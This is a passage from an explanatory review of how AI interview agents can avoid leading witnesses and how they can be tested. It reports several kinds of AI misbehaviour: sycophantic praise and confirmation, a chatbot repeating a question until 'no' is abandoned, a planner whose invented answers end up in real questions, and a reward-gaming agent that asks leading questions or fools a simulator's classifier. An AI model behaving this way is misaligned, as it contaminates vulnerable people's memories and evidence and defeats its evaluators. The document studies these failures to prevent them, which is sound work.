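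The evidence on children is weaker. In *Robot-Mediated Interviews*, a hidden person operated the robot KASPAR. The children spoke an average of 359 words to it and 373 to the adult interviewer, and used about 12 relevant key words with each. The published test result is consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about 88 fewer words with the robot to 59 more. The interviews were about a school talent show, which gave the children little to hide.

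The same paper describes an experiment by Bethel and colleagues that addressed the question more directly. They gave 41 children aged four and five a secret and later encouraged them to tell it to a robot and to an adult. The numerical results were inconclusive. The more recent experiments in which a language model built rapport with children tested memory for a mock event, so they do not show whether a child would tell the model about something shameful. The psychiatric intake study described earlier compared a model's questions with clinicians' questions, but more inviting questions do not guarantee that patients reveal more.

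### How many false reports a direct question costs

Even if a direct question leads to more true reports, its value depends on how many of the people asked have been abused. Suppose, using invented rates, that 60% of people who have been abused report abuse when given an open prompt, as do 1% of people who have not. With a direct question, the rates rise to 80% and 10%. The table applies these rates to two groups of 1,000 people.

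| Group and question | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true | Victims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 victims, open prompt | 60 | 9 | 87% | 40 |
| 100 victims, direct question | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 500 victims, open prompt | 300 | 5 | 98% | 200 |
| 500 victims, direct question | 400 | 50 | 89% | 100 |

In the first group, asking the direct question identifies 20 more victims but also produces 81 more false reports, about four for each extra victim. In the second group, it identifies 100 more victims and produces 45 more false reports, fewer than one for every two extra victims. The same chatbot asking the same questions could therefore be reliable in a clinic for children social workers already suspect are victims, but unreliable in a school that uses it with every pupil.

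The result also depends heavily on the rate of false reports. If the rates from the girls' check-ups applied to the first group, a direct question would produce 86 true reports and about 26 false ones, so 77% of the reports would be true. With the pressure the McMartin interviewers used, false reports would far outnumber true ones.

A hospital that screens for suicide risk may reasonably prefer direct questions, because a false report usually leads to further assessment, while a missed patient may die. In a criminal case, however, the report may be the main evidence, and a false one can send an innocent person to prison. *Clinical practice*, an article on recognising child sexual abuse, therefore treats a child's free account of genital touch as much stronger evidence than a "yes" to a closed question.

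Screening for abuse is harder because it can turn into evidence-gathering. A false report may lead to an investigation or separate a child from a parent, and the screening question may plant a detail that the child repeats to the police. Asking the open prompt first helps, as long as the record separates the two sets of answers. Suppose everyone in the first group who reports abuse when given the open prompt would also report it when asked the direct question. The open prompt produces 69 reports, of which 87% are true. The direct question then adds 101 more, of which only 20% are true. An investigator who received all 170 reports without the question that prompted each one could not tell which were more likely to be true.

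## How an interview agent can be built not to lead

The simplest safeguard is for a person to write the main questions in advance, have colleagues check them for suggestion, and let the model write only a limited number of follow-ups. This prevents the model from introducing suggestion into the main questions.

### Fixed main questions

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that works this way. A researcher writes an interview guide and can have the software ask the main questions in order and word for word. Language models handle narrow tasks. One writes follow-up questions, and another can reword a main question to fit what the person has already said. Others make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the person has refused to answer or has had enough follow-ups. After a refusal, the software moves on instead of asking the same question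 in a new form.

AI interviewers seem able to keep to a script. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), an assessment of AI voice interviewers, found three studies of them, and none reported that the AI had invented questions or changed their order.

The weak point of this design is the follow-up questions, which the model composes itself. Guven and colleagues used the design to compare an AI interviewer with human interviewers. Their guide had 14 scripted questions, but follow-ups could bring the total to 44, and seven of the 20 AI interviews reached that limit. In those seven, the model composed about two-thirds of the questions. On the first day it also repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long, irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system, but a police force could not discard a child's first interview if the same problems occurred.

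Rewording a person's earlier answer is also risky. In one of Gårdhus and colleagues' examples, the software begins a question with "You said that you mainly use AI to help with writing tasks", which is harmless if the person did say "mainly". But if a witness said that a man might have had a knife, a careless rewording could drop the "might", so forensic users should probably switch this feature off.

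Designers could also write all the follow-ups in advance, but it is unclear how much information this would lose. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites one study in which GPT-4 drew less detailed feedback than a prepared list of follow-ups did, and two that suggest generated follow-ups can deepen answers. One compromise is to insert the witness's own word into a fixed sentence, as the Minhas chatbot did.

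### Written rules

If the model composes its own questions, developers can put rules for them in the prompt. The prompt in *AI Conversational Interviewing* includes rules to ask one question at a time, suggest no possible answers, take no position on whether an answer is right, and go on to the next question if the person doesn't know. Such rules take almost no effort to add, and a court could read them. Shorter sets may work better. Järvilehto and colleagues found that detailed guidelines made GPT-4's questions long and complicated. Even with four brief rules, though, most of the questions it asked the child avatars were of non-recommended types.

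Rules can also conflict. Anugraha and colleagues reprint a version of the same prompt, written for an interviewer called InterviewGPT. This version also includes an instruction to get as much information as possible from people who give short answers. When Ivey and colleagues tested InterviewGPT, it tended to repeat a question if the answer was insufficient. One participant complained that it had asked the same thing six times and that the answer was no.

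Children and people with cognitive disabilities often give short answers, so they would be asked the same question again most often, and they may conclude that "no" was the wrong answer. Developers can reduce the conflict between the prompt's rules by ranking them, so that the rule accepting "no" and "I don't know" as complete answers overrides the others.

Another rule is for the model to periodically restate what the person has said and ask whether it has understood. This works with someone who will correct a mistake, but a person who tends to say yes may accept an inaccurate summary, which then looks like part of their own account.

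### A second model that checks each question

If an interview agent relies only on written rules, the same model has to keep the conversation going and check its own questions. Developers can give the checking to a separate model. The interviewer model drafts a question, and the checker reads it alongside the transcript. If the question is leading, the checker rejects it before the person sees it, and the interviewer tries again.

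Li and Cai included automatic bias checks in their design for interviewing children, but did not measure how well the checks work. MimiTalk, a commercial interviewer, has a supervising model that reviews the conversation and advises the model asking the questions. The prompt that Anugraha and colleagues used has the supervisor consider depth, engagement, coverage and flow, but does not mention leading questions. The supervisor also cannot block a leading question.

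Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, tested how well GPT-4o could spot bad questions in interviews about what people want from software. They gave it an interviewee's answer, the interviewer's next question and a description of one common mistake, and asked whether the question made that mistake. GPT-4o judged 30 questions against 14 mistakes, and 81% of its 420 judgements matched those of a human analyst.

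That figure overstates how well GPT-4o did, because two people marking mistakes at random, at the same rates as GPT-4o and the analyst, would agree about 52% of the time. GPT-4o found just under three-quarters of the mistakes that the analyst found. Of the 30 questions, the analyst thought five were unsuitable for the person answering them, and GPT-4o flagged none. The two still agreed 83% of the time on that mistake because it was rare. Unsuitable questions may be among the most important mistakes to catch in interviews with vulnerable people.

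Ivey and colleagues also tested whether a model could identify leading questions, which were not among the 14 mistakes. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate ten-turn interview excerpts on leading questions and four other measures, then compared its ratings with those of three experts. Across the five measures, the model's agreement with the experts' median rating ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, while the experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.62 to 0.70. The model therefore agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other. However, the test used completed interviews with adults, and a ten-turn excerpt may not show who first mentioned a detail such as a push.

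Even a good checker lets some leading questions through. Suppose an interviewer drafts 30 questions, each with a 10% chance of being leading, and the checker stops three-quarters of the leading ones. The chance that at least one leading question reaches the witness is 1 − 0.975³⁰, or about 53%. The real figure could be higher if the interviewer and checker models were trained in similar ways and overlook the same assumptions.

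A checker can also suggest a better question. Online raters compared replacement questions written by GPT-4o and by the analyst, and judged that GPT-4o's avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs. In a witness interview, the checker should also check the interviewer's reactions, since a remark like "that matches what we know" can do harm even though it isn't a question. To judge a question or a reaction, the checker needs to know what the witness has said and how sure they were.

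### A reasoning procedure built with Russell Hurlburt

*Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer that keeps such a record. It carries out Descriptive Experience Sampling, a method the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed to study what people think, feel and perceive in everyday life. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random, and they note what they were experiencing at that moment. An interviewer later helps them describe the experience.

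The method is unrelated to crime, but its interviewers face a similar difficulty. They cannot independently check what a participant experienced, and the participant may readily accept a description that the interviewer offers.

Hurlburt, a co-author, has made several hundred hours of expert interviews public. The team first told a language model to read the transcripts and interview in his style. When it interviewed volunteers, the model strayed from the moment of the beep, missed unclear descriptions, accepted answers too readily, and was sycophantic. The examples of good interviewing were not enough to overcome its usual behavior.

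The researchers then wrote out the judgements an expert makes before speaking. After each reply, the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) works through four steps.

1. It appraises the answer. If the reply describes an experience, the model rates it on 11 qualities, such as whether the person distinguishes what they directly noticed from what they inferred. It also judges how closely the person is in touch with the experience, under the rule that "fluency is not access". A confident but general statement, such as "I was thinking about my brother", counts as weak until concrete details emerge.
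2. It updates a record with three categories: in the experience, uncertain, and not in the experience. New information goes under "uncertain" and moves only when the interview has clearly established it.
3. It chooses a strategy, with one to three things to clarify. If repeated attempts to clarify the same point have not helped, it must change its approach or move on.
4. It composes one question, in the participant's own words, that presupposes nothing about what the experience was.

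The record makes it harder to treat a guess as a fact. For the patient who told a hospital chatbot that she might have been a bit dizzy before her fall, the model would list the dizziness under "uncertain" and could not ask how long it lasted. It could ask, "What, if anything, did you notice just before you fell?" If she described the room spinning, the dizziness would move to the first category. If she said she had felt fine and tripped on a rug, it would move to the third, and the model would have a written reason not to bring it up again.

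Hurlburt's method requires questions to be "open-beginninged" as well as open-ended, meaning that they do not assume there is anything to report. "What did he do to you?" is open-ended, because a child can answer at any length, but it is not open-beginninged, because it assumes that he did something.

Carmon and colleagues also forbid the model to confirm a participant's interpretation or offer generic praise. They ban praise because, they say, language models are sycophantic. Participants return for several interviews, so a model that praised vivid answers could teach them to give more vivid ones. The model must also accept "I don't know" as useful information and not try to override it. Otherwise people may start to invent answers. Zaragoza's interviewers forced people who had watched a film to guess, and some later remembered their inventions as real.

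A wellbeing rule takes priority over all four steps. If the participant seems distressed, the model pauses, offers to end the interview and refers them to the human researchers.

The evidence that this works is still informal. The team gave the model participants' answers from expert interviews, compared its strategies with the human interviewer's, and revised the instructions until the early differences disappeared. Because they tuned the system on these comparisons, the match does not show how well it would do in new interviews. Hurlburt reviewed transcripts, and the team tried the system on simulated participants and on researchers. They do not report how often the system asked leading questions. They call validation against expert interviews the next step and note that the system reflects one practitioner's style.

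The procedure can also fail because the same model appraises the answer, keeps the record and writes the question in a single run, so no second model checks its work. If it wrongly lists a guess as established, it carries the mistake into every later turn. To save time, it sends the question before writing out its analysis, so the saved record may not match the reasoning behind the question.

Adapting the method for witnesses would raise further problems. "Established" could mean only that the witness had clearly said something, but police might misread it as "true". Repeatedly asking a child about an uncertain detail could push them to commit to a guess. Carmon and colleagues also warn that an interview conducted entirely in words may disadvantage some neurodivergent people.

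### SparkMe's objective with a penalty for suggestion

An interviewer can have careful rules and still pursue a goal that leading questions serve. SparkMe, the interviewer by Anugraha and colleagues, aims to maximise the score given earlier:

U = αC − βL + γE

The score rises with coverage of planned topics (C) and new themes (E), and falls with length (L). In the main evaluation, the guide had 48 subtopics. Fully covering one added 1/48 to the score, each new theme added 1/24, and each question after the first ten subtracted 1/72.

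With these weights, asking a leading question can raise the score. Suppose an abuse inquiry lists touching by a teacher as a subtopic, and a child would describe it fully after either two open questions or one leading question. The leading question would raise the score by 1/48 − 1/72, or about 0.007. The two open questions would lower it by the same amount, since 1/48 − 2/72 is about −0.007. An agent that maximised this score would therefore ask the leading question, and it would drop the subject if the only alternative were to ask the two open questions.

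The formula offers some protection. SparkMe checks for context, actions and results before it counts a subtopic as covered, so a bare "yes" should earn the interviewer little credit. But the interviewer would get full credit if a witness took up a suggestion and elaborated on it.

SparkMe plans ahead by simulating the conversation, which creates another risk because the answers it invents can end up in its real questions. In one published example, the interviewee was a simulated lawyer, and the planner imagined the lawyer using AI to "stress-test my own assumptions". SparkMe then asked how the lawyer intentionally designed such interactions, if they thought of AI as "a kind of 'stress test'" for their reasoning. The lawyer replied that they treated AI as a deliberate stress test. The extract does not include the whole conversation, so the lawyer may have used the phrase earlier. If not, it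 passed from an invented answer into a question and then into the lawyer's account. In a criminal case, an invented assault could enter an interviewee's account in the same way.

A designer could add the missing penalty for suggestion:

U = αC − βL + γE − δS

Here S is the total number of details the interviewer mentions first, guesses it treats as facts and answers it confirms, and δ is the penalty for each. If a leading question saves k open questions, the interviewer still gains by asking it unless δ is greater than kβ. To deter a leading question that saves five open questions, for example, δ would have to exceed 5/72, more than three times the value of covering a subtopic.

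A fixed penalty for leading questions is hard to set, because with a reluctant witness a single leading question might save many open ones. A firm rule would be safer for the evidence. It would bar the planner from choosing a question that introduces a detail unless open prompts have failed and the interview has reached the stage where the protocol allows direct questions.

### SparkMe's leading-question evaluation

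Anugraha and colleagues checked for leading questions after interviewing 70 workers about AI in their jobs, half with SparkMe and half with MimiTalk. A model trained to grade text against written criteria scored the interviewers' questions as 1 (strongly leading), 2 (mildly leading) or 3 (clean). Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also read 20 of the transcripts and rated, among other things, how far the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions.

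| Measure in the study by Anugraha and colleagues | SparkMe | MimiTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for clean questions (1 to 3) | 2.958 | 2.973 |
| Questions scored as strongly leading | 2 | 3 |
| Experts' rating for not imposing assumptions (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 4.20 |
| Interviewees' rating of the overall experience (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 3.49 |

SparkMe and MimiTalk reportedly asked few leading questions. The averages suggest that about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's were at least mildly leading. At that rate, a SparkMe interview of 38 questions would contain one or two. That may not matter much in research on office work, but one leading question could be enough to damage a child's evidence.

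The scale may also miss the most successful suggestions. A question counts as strongly leading only if the reply gives reason to doubt that the answer was the person's own. Someone who has fully accepted a false detail may answer without any sign of doubt, so the question would score no worse than "mildly leading". It would be better to score each question without looking at the reply.

The experts' ratings weakly suggest that SparkMe led more than MimiTalk, although the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.27). In their written comments, the experts described MimiTalk's questions as generally shorter and more neutral, and some of SparkMe's as wordy, multi-part or strongly framed. They also thought SparkMe was better at following up what people said, so it may have both probed more deeply and led more.

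### Training signals

The interviewers described above run on general-purpose models that their designers steered with instructions. Developers could instead change a model's default behaviour by training it with rewards for good interviews. Anugraha and colleagues suggest training a model on simulated interviewees with their formula as the reward, but have not tried it. Unless the reward penalises suggestion, this training could teach a model to lead interviewees.

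Interviewees' satisfaction is the easiest reward to collect when training an interview agent. Developers of general chatbots have already trained on users' approval, with the sycophantic results OpenAI saw in 2025. An interview agent could raise its ratings by praising people and agreeing with them, because people tend to trust a model more when it takes their side. In the SparkMe study, interviewees clearly preferred SparkMe, but the experts gave MimiTalk a higher average score for not imposing assumptions. Training on satisfaction would therefore have favoured SparkMe, even though it may have led interviewees more.

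Developers could also pay experts to rate individual questions, then train a reward model to predict those ratings. The studies by Anugraha and by Ivey used expert ratings to evaluate interviewers, not to train them. Expert ratings cost much more than satisfaction scores, and experts don't always agree. Their agreement on whether SparkMe and MimiTalk had imposed assumptions was only 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

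A model could earn high expert ratings by imitating the form of good questions. "Tell me about the time he pushed you" is phrased as an invitation, but it is leading if nobody has mentioned a push. Raters would need the whole transcript up to that point to notice the problem. The model could also avoid leading questions by repeatedly asking "Is there anything else?", which seldom helps, so raters would have to mark down questions that achieve nothing.

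A third option is to train the model with simulated witnesses whose memories the developers know. The developers could reward the model for each true detail it obtains and penalise it for each false one. Järvilehto and colleagues used child avatars that could support this kind of training, but they used them only to test GPT-4, not to train it.

The penalty λ is difficult to set because a severe one rewards an interviewer for finding out very little. GPT-4 obtained an average of 1.56 true details and 0.38 false ones from the avatars, while professionals who had received feedback obtained 5.38 and 0.94. If λ is above about 7, GPT-4 scores higher than those professionals, even though it obtained less than a third as many true details.

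A mild penalty for false details still rewards an interview model for asking leading questions. Suppose the model gains 1 point for each true detail a simulated child reports and loses λ points for each false one. If it asks a leading question based on a case summary and the child always agrees, the average reward is p − λ(1 − p), where p is the probability that the summary is right. This is positive whenever p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so leading is rewarded if summaries are right more than half the time when λ is 1, or more than 80% of the time when λ is 4. Developers can remove much of this incentive by rewarding only details that the witness mentions first, and by including many training cases in which the summary is wrong.

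A model can also learn to exploit the simulation. The avatar software chooses its answers partly by classifying the question, and its classifications often differ from those of human coders. Over thousands of practice interviews, a model could learn to ask leading questions that the software misclassifies as open. Simulated witnesses can also be suggestible only in the ways their designers specify. Ivey and colleagues instruct their simulated people with poor memories to accept many of the details that a question presupposes, which would somewhat discourage a model from presupposing them. The researchers left out cognitive impairment because it was complex, high-stakes and relatively rare, so practising on these simulated people would not teach a model how to interview someone with dementia or an intellectual disability.

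## How an interview agent can be tested

Even if a developer writes careful rules, adds a checker and penalises suggestion, the finished agent may still lead people. Researchers can test for this in three ways. They can code the questions in its transcripts by type. They can have it interview simulated people who are silent, confused or eager to please, which exposes nobody to harm. They can also have it interview real people about a mock event, staged or filmed so that the researchers know the details, and check how the agent affects their accounts. Only the mock-event test can measure contamination of human memory, because a transcript does not reveal what somebody remembers and a simulated person remembers only what a designer wrote. It is also the slowest and most expensive test, so it makes sense to run it last.

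### Scoring a transcript

Suppose an agent interviews the seven-year-old who saw a man take a bag in the park. The child gives seven answers: (1) a man took a bag and a lady shouted; (2) the man was tall and might have had a knife; (3) the knife was silver; (4) it was in his pocket; (5) he ran away; (6) yes, he ran to a car; and (7) the lady was cross. The table gives a code for each of the agent's eight turns.

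| Agent's turn | Question type | Detail introduced | Previous answer confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Tell me everything that happened in the park." | Invitation | None | No answer yet |
| 2. "That's right. Tell me more about the man." | Cued invitation | None | Yes |
| 3. "Good, that matches. Tell me more about the knife." | Cued invitation | None | Yes |
| 4. "Yes, it was. Where did he keep it?" | Directive | None | Yes |
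| 5. "That makes sense. What happened next?" | Invitation | None | Yes |
| 6. "Exactly. Did he run to a car?" | Option-posing | A car | Yes |
| 7. "I thought so. You said a lady shouted. Tell me more about that." | Cued invitation | None | Yes |
| 8. "What did she shout?" | Directive | None | No |

Seven of the eight questions (88%) are of recommended types, well above the 71% that professionals with feedback reached when they questioned child avatars. The agent introduced only one detail, the car. But it confirmed six of the seven answers it could react to, although it could not know whether any of them was true.

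The agent also asked about "the knife" when the child had said only that the man might have had one, so a coder needs a separate count of guesses treated as facts. Under the penalty for suggestion proposed for SparkMe, this interview would score 8, for one new detail, one guess and six confirming reactions. If the developer deleted the reactions and kept the questions, the penalty would fall to 2, but the share of recommended questions would stay at 88%. Researchers who reported only question types could not tell the two versions apart, although reactions did nearly as much harm as misleading questions in the robbery experiment.

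How a question is categorized also depends on the coding scheme. *AI avatar tells you what happened* (Haginoya, Ibe and colleagues, 2023) lists "Did your dad do something bad to you?" as a suggestive question. *A Combination of Outcome and Process Feedback Enhances Performance in Simulations*, which reports on an earlier study of child avatars, lists "Did she do something bad?" as option-posing. The question about the car could fall into either category. Counting introduced details avoids having to choose between them, because the child had not mentioned a car.

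Trained people often classify questions differently even when they use the same coding scheme. In *Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback*, two sets of human coders chose the same type for 74% of questions. Haginoya and colleagues' software agreed with human coders on 72% of questions when sorting them into recommended and non-recommended, and on 52% when sorting them into 11 types.

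Software is now much better at recognising the form of a question. *Automated Question Type Coding Of Forensic Interviews And Trial Testimony* (2025) describes a language model trained on 351,920 questions that interviewers and lawyers had put to children in sexual abuse cases. Its coding matched that of human coders 95% of the time. But it sorts questions into invitations, "wh-" questions, option-posing questions and non-questions, with no category for suggestive ones. Haginoya and colleagues' software uses a list of suspicious keywords that is meant to catch suggestive invitations, such as "Tell me about someone hurting you". The list is a crude substitute for tracking what the child has said.

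### InterviewPlayground

In October 2026, Ivey and colleagues released InterviewPlayground, a program in which AI interviewers question simulated people. Each simulated person has a short biography, 200 invented memories, and a low, medium or high level of six traits: knowledge of the topic, understanding of the questions, capacity for self-reflection, memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose. When an interviewer asks a question, the software retrieves the five memories that best match it, with random errors that depend on the person's memory level. A language model then writes the reply.

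Ivey and colleagues tested whether simulated interviews predict real ones. They used five AI interviewers (InterviewGPT, LLMRoleplay, MimiTalk, SparkMe and StorySage) and three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI in office work. Each interviewer questioned 30 real people on each topic for up to half an hour, 450 people in all. Each also questioned 30 simulated people per topic. All five ran on the same language model, GPT-5.4 mini, so differences between them came from their designs.

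Ivey and colleagues compared the two sets of interviews on 12 measures and found an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the simulated results predicted the human ones perfectly. The correlation was 0.98 for the number of leading questions, but only 0.60 for how comfortable people felt and 0.67 for how they rated the experience.

A question counted as leading if its wording suggested an expected answer, contained an assumption or otherwise steered the person. Gemini 3.1 Pro used this definition to identify leading questions in the transcripts. Its agreement with the three experts' median judgement was 0.70, compared with 0.68 among the experts. Ivey and colleagues do not tabulate how many leading questions each interviewer asked, so the study does not identify the safest design.

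The correlation of 0.98 means that the interviewers that led simulated people most also led real people most, though the counts need not have matched. Gemini also judged both sets of transcripts, so if it misread one interviewer's style, it would have made the same mistake in both sets, which would have raised the correlation. The correlation rests on 15 pairs of studies, but these involved only five interviewers.

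The quality of the simulation made little difference to the correlation for leading questions. When Ivey and colleagues generated the simulated people with a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, that correlation was still 0.93, although the average correlation fell to 0.62. How often these interviewers asked leading questions seems to have depended mainly on the interviewers themselves. If so, a developer can count leading questions at low cost with fairly crude simulated people.

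None of the 12 measures assesses whether an answer is true, and the researchers could not check the opinions and experiences people described. Ivey and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their simulation predicts what an interviewer will ask, but no evidence about how its questions affect memory.

The simulation also leaves out much of what makes people vulnerable. Its simulated people had no mental or physical impairments, and they were too open about distress. Real participants who disliked talking about sensitive subjects, such as discrimination, often hid this from the interviewer and reported it in a survey afterwards. Simulated participants tended to say so during the interview, with remarks such as "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer then moved on. An agent could therefore seem considerate in simulation but keep pressing a real person who is too polite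 or frightened to object.

Simulated people have similar faults in other fields. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were more polite than real ones and volunteered more specific information, which can make an agent look more competent than it is. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users of coding and writing assistants and found that the simulators failed to reproduce much of the range of real behaviour.

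### How child avatars produce true and false details

Haginoya and colleagues describe the fixed rules followed by the avatars that GPT-4 interviewed. Half of the avatars have memories of abuse, and the others have an innocent explanation for whatever raised suspicion. A recommended question has a 20% chance of drawing out one of a four-year-old avatar's nine true details, and a 25% chance with a six-year-old. The details come in a fixed order, and the last four contain what an interviewer needs to work out what happened.

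Non-recommended questions never produce these details. If an interviewer asks "Did your dad hurt you?" and an avatar with no memory of abuse says yes, the software records a false detail. In the version that *Online Simulation Training* describes, a four-year-old avatar gave this false "yes" 30% of the time. An interviewer who asked five such questions would have an 83% chance of creating at least one false detail (1 − 0.7⁵). A forced choice can also create a false detail. An avatar asked whether her dad or her uncle was at home may choose her uncle when neither was there.

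An interviewer who asked only recommended questions would need, on average, at least 45 to hear all nine details from an avatar of a four-year-old. In Haginoya and colleagues' study, professionals asked about 30 questions of all kinds in their first ten-minute interview. A low count of true details may therefore reflect the time limit as much as the interviewer's skill.

A more serious limit is that the avatars respond according to the type of question asked and have no rule for responding to praise. An agent that called a child brave after every accusation could get the same answers as one that stayed neutral. The avatars can therefore show whether an agent asks risky questions, but they are nearly useless for testing confirmatory feedback.

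### What a simulated suggestible witness would need

A better test witness would have a known memory and separate settings for different kinds of suggestibility. Two of these could come from the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale: yield, how often the witness goes along with leading questions, and shift, how often it changes its answers under pressure. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, tested 560 students and found that yield and shift were distinct factors, so a single suggestibility setting would not be enough.

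In an invented example, a simulated witness accepts 30% of leading questions about things that never happened, and changes 40% of its refusals to "yes" when the agent repeats the question or sounds disappointed. An agent that asks a leading question once would get a false detail 30% of the time, while one that asks once more after every "no" would get one 58% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40).

The simulated witness would also need a setting for whether an accepted detail enters its memory. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* describes a version of the Gudjonsson scale in which children recall the story again a week after the misleading questions. A child who includes a suggested detail in the later account has probably taken it into memory, while a child who leaves it out may only have been complying. If half of the accepted details persisted in the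 simulated witness, the agent that asked twice would leave a false detail in 29% of later accounts. The designer could make accepted details more likely to persist when the agent confirms an answer, so that praise leads to more false details in later accounts.

The rates should probably vary with the question. According to *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, the scale's 15 misleading questions consist of five true-or-false questions, five that offer two false alternatives, and five about plausible details that the story neither confirms nor rules out. The witness should also resist in different ways, because an agent might accept a firm "no" but keep pressing after "I don't know". Gudjonsson and colleagues distinguish children who say no, children who say they don't know, and children who explain what is wrong with the question.

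Ordinary software should decide by chance whether the simulated witness gives way, and the language model should only put that decision into words. Otherwise the model's own sycophancy could interfere with the test. It might give way when asked "Are you sure?", whatever shift rate the designer had set. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) likens this tendency to human suggestibility. The designer can check the simulated witness by giving it the Gudjonsson scale. With a yield rate of 30%, it should accept the suggestion in four or five of the 15 misleading questions.

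*Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes WitnessSim, a program for training lawyers that separates tracking a witness's state from writing the witness's answers. It keeps six numbers for each witness, including composure, knowledge and agreeableness. Formulas update these numbers after every question, and a leading question adds to the witness's stress. A language model then writes an answer that matches the updated state.

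But these simulated witnesses are built to withstand pressure. When Vetticaden and colleagues put a series of five increasingly accusatory leading premises to cooperative witnesses, none accepted all five. This resistance is useful to lawyers practising cross-examination, but it means an interview agent could lead such a witness repeatedly and produce few false details. The simulated witnesses' emotions also varied less over an interview than those of real witnesses. Three lawyers compared real and simulated testimony, and two showed no consistent preference. The third, who had worked on similar simulations, identified the real testimony in 45 of 50 cases.

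A simulated witness of this kind can show how often an agent creates the conditions for a false report, but not how many false reports would follow in reality, because the designer chose the rates. The scale is validated in children from age seven, so settings for a four-year-old would have to come from other experiments and would be less certain.

### Stress tests

An agent that behaves well in easy interviews may still ask leading questions in hard ones, so testers should create hard interviews deliberately. They can put a theory of the case into the agent's instructions, then swap it for the opposite theory and compare the questions the agent asks under each. They can also plant a harmless false detail, such as a green hat, in the case summary and nowhere else. If the agent asks about a hat, it must have taken the idea from the summary, and a text search will find the question.

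In a second stress test, the child stays silent. *Talking Past Each Other* (Wolfman, Brown and Jose, 2019) examined 103 interviews with children aged 6 to 16 about suspected sexual abuse. The children gave no response to 17% of broad open prompts, compared with 4% of closed ones. If each broad prompt had an independent 17% chance of getting no response, an interviewer who used ten would meet at least one silence 84% of the time. Silence is therefore routine, and an agent can usually get an answer by asking a closed question.

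In the test, the simulated child would say nothing, or "I don't know", for ten turns. Testers would record when the agent first stops using open prompts, whether it introduces a detail and whether it repeats a question. Ending the interview without an answer should count as a pass, because a developer who counts it as a failure will teach the agent to push for an answer.

Testers should also have the witness ask "Was that right?" after a true answer, a false answer and a guess. A safe agent replies the same way each time, for example by saying that it was not there and does not know. "You're doing really well" fails, because a witness who has just asked for a verdict will probably take the praise as one. Even a neutral reply fails if the agent gives it only after false answers, since the witness could learn to read it as a "no".

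Real witnesses often have more than one interview. *Exploratory assessments of child abuse* (2016) covers 66 interviews with 24 children aged three to six, each interviewed two to four times. To imitate this, testers can give the agent notes from an earlier interview that contain one false detail, then compare its questions with those of the same agent without notes. If the false detail is a car, an agent that opens the second interview with "Last time you told me about the car" has repeated the error, even if its wording is otherwise faultless.

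If the agent will speak aloud, testers need to run all of these tests through its microphone and speech recognition. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites an average word error rate of about 10.9% for live transcription. If the software transcribes a witness's "gum" as "gun", the agent could ask an apparently well-formed question about a weapon nobody mentioned, and a test that uses only typed answers would miss the error.

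### How many clean questions are enough

If an agent asks 300 questions and none is leading, its true rate of leading questions could still be about 1%. An agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of asking 300 questions without a leading one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 1% is roughly the highest rate that a tester cannot rule out with the usual 95% confidence. When none of the questions in a test is leading, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the number of questions. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, none of them leading.

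A rate of 1% is high for a criminal investigation. In interviews of 30 questions, about 26% would contain at least one leading question.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent and that the judge notices every leading one, and neither is likely. An agent that accepts a guess early may build the next ten questions on it, so it is safer to count interviews than questions. Three hundred questions might come from only ten interviews, and ten clean interviews are compatible with a true rate of one contaminated interview in four. If the judge misses a quarter of leading questions, finding none in 300 is compatible with a rate of about 1.3%.

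To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of interviews contain a leading question, testers would need about 300 interviews without one. They would need another 300 or so for each group they want to make that claim about, and for each new version of the model. Testers can run that many interviews in simulation, but not in experiments on children.

### Interviews about a mock event

An agent that passes the simulated tests can then question real people about a mock event, as ChatGPT did with children in a study by Sun and colleagues. The agent should choose its own questions, which the chatbots in the robbery experiment did not do.

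A good experiment would randomly assign people to the agent, a trained human interviewer or no first interview. Guven and colleagues show one way to keep the comparison fair. Their AI and human interviewers had the same guidelines, chat window and typing animation. The researchers told participants which kind of interviewer they had, and acknowledge that this may have affected participants' behaviour. This matters less when testing an interview agent, because most people who use one ought to know that it is a machine, and the experiment should measure its effect on people who know.

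A week later, a different interviewer who has not seen the first transcript should ask everyone for a free account, and then ask where each detail came from. Researchers can then check each false detail against the transcript of the first interview. A false detail that the agent mentioned first is probably contamination, while one that the person volunteered is an ordinary error unless the agent confirmed it. The group that had no first interview shows how many errors people make without one.

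Such experiments need more people than most of those described so far. If false memories vary as much as they did in the robbery experiment, researchers would need about 110 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 9.6 percentage points. They would need just over 300 per group to show that an agent is no more than five points worse than a human interviewer. A small study that finds no significant difference between the two is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

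### Limits on misleading vulnerable people

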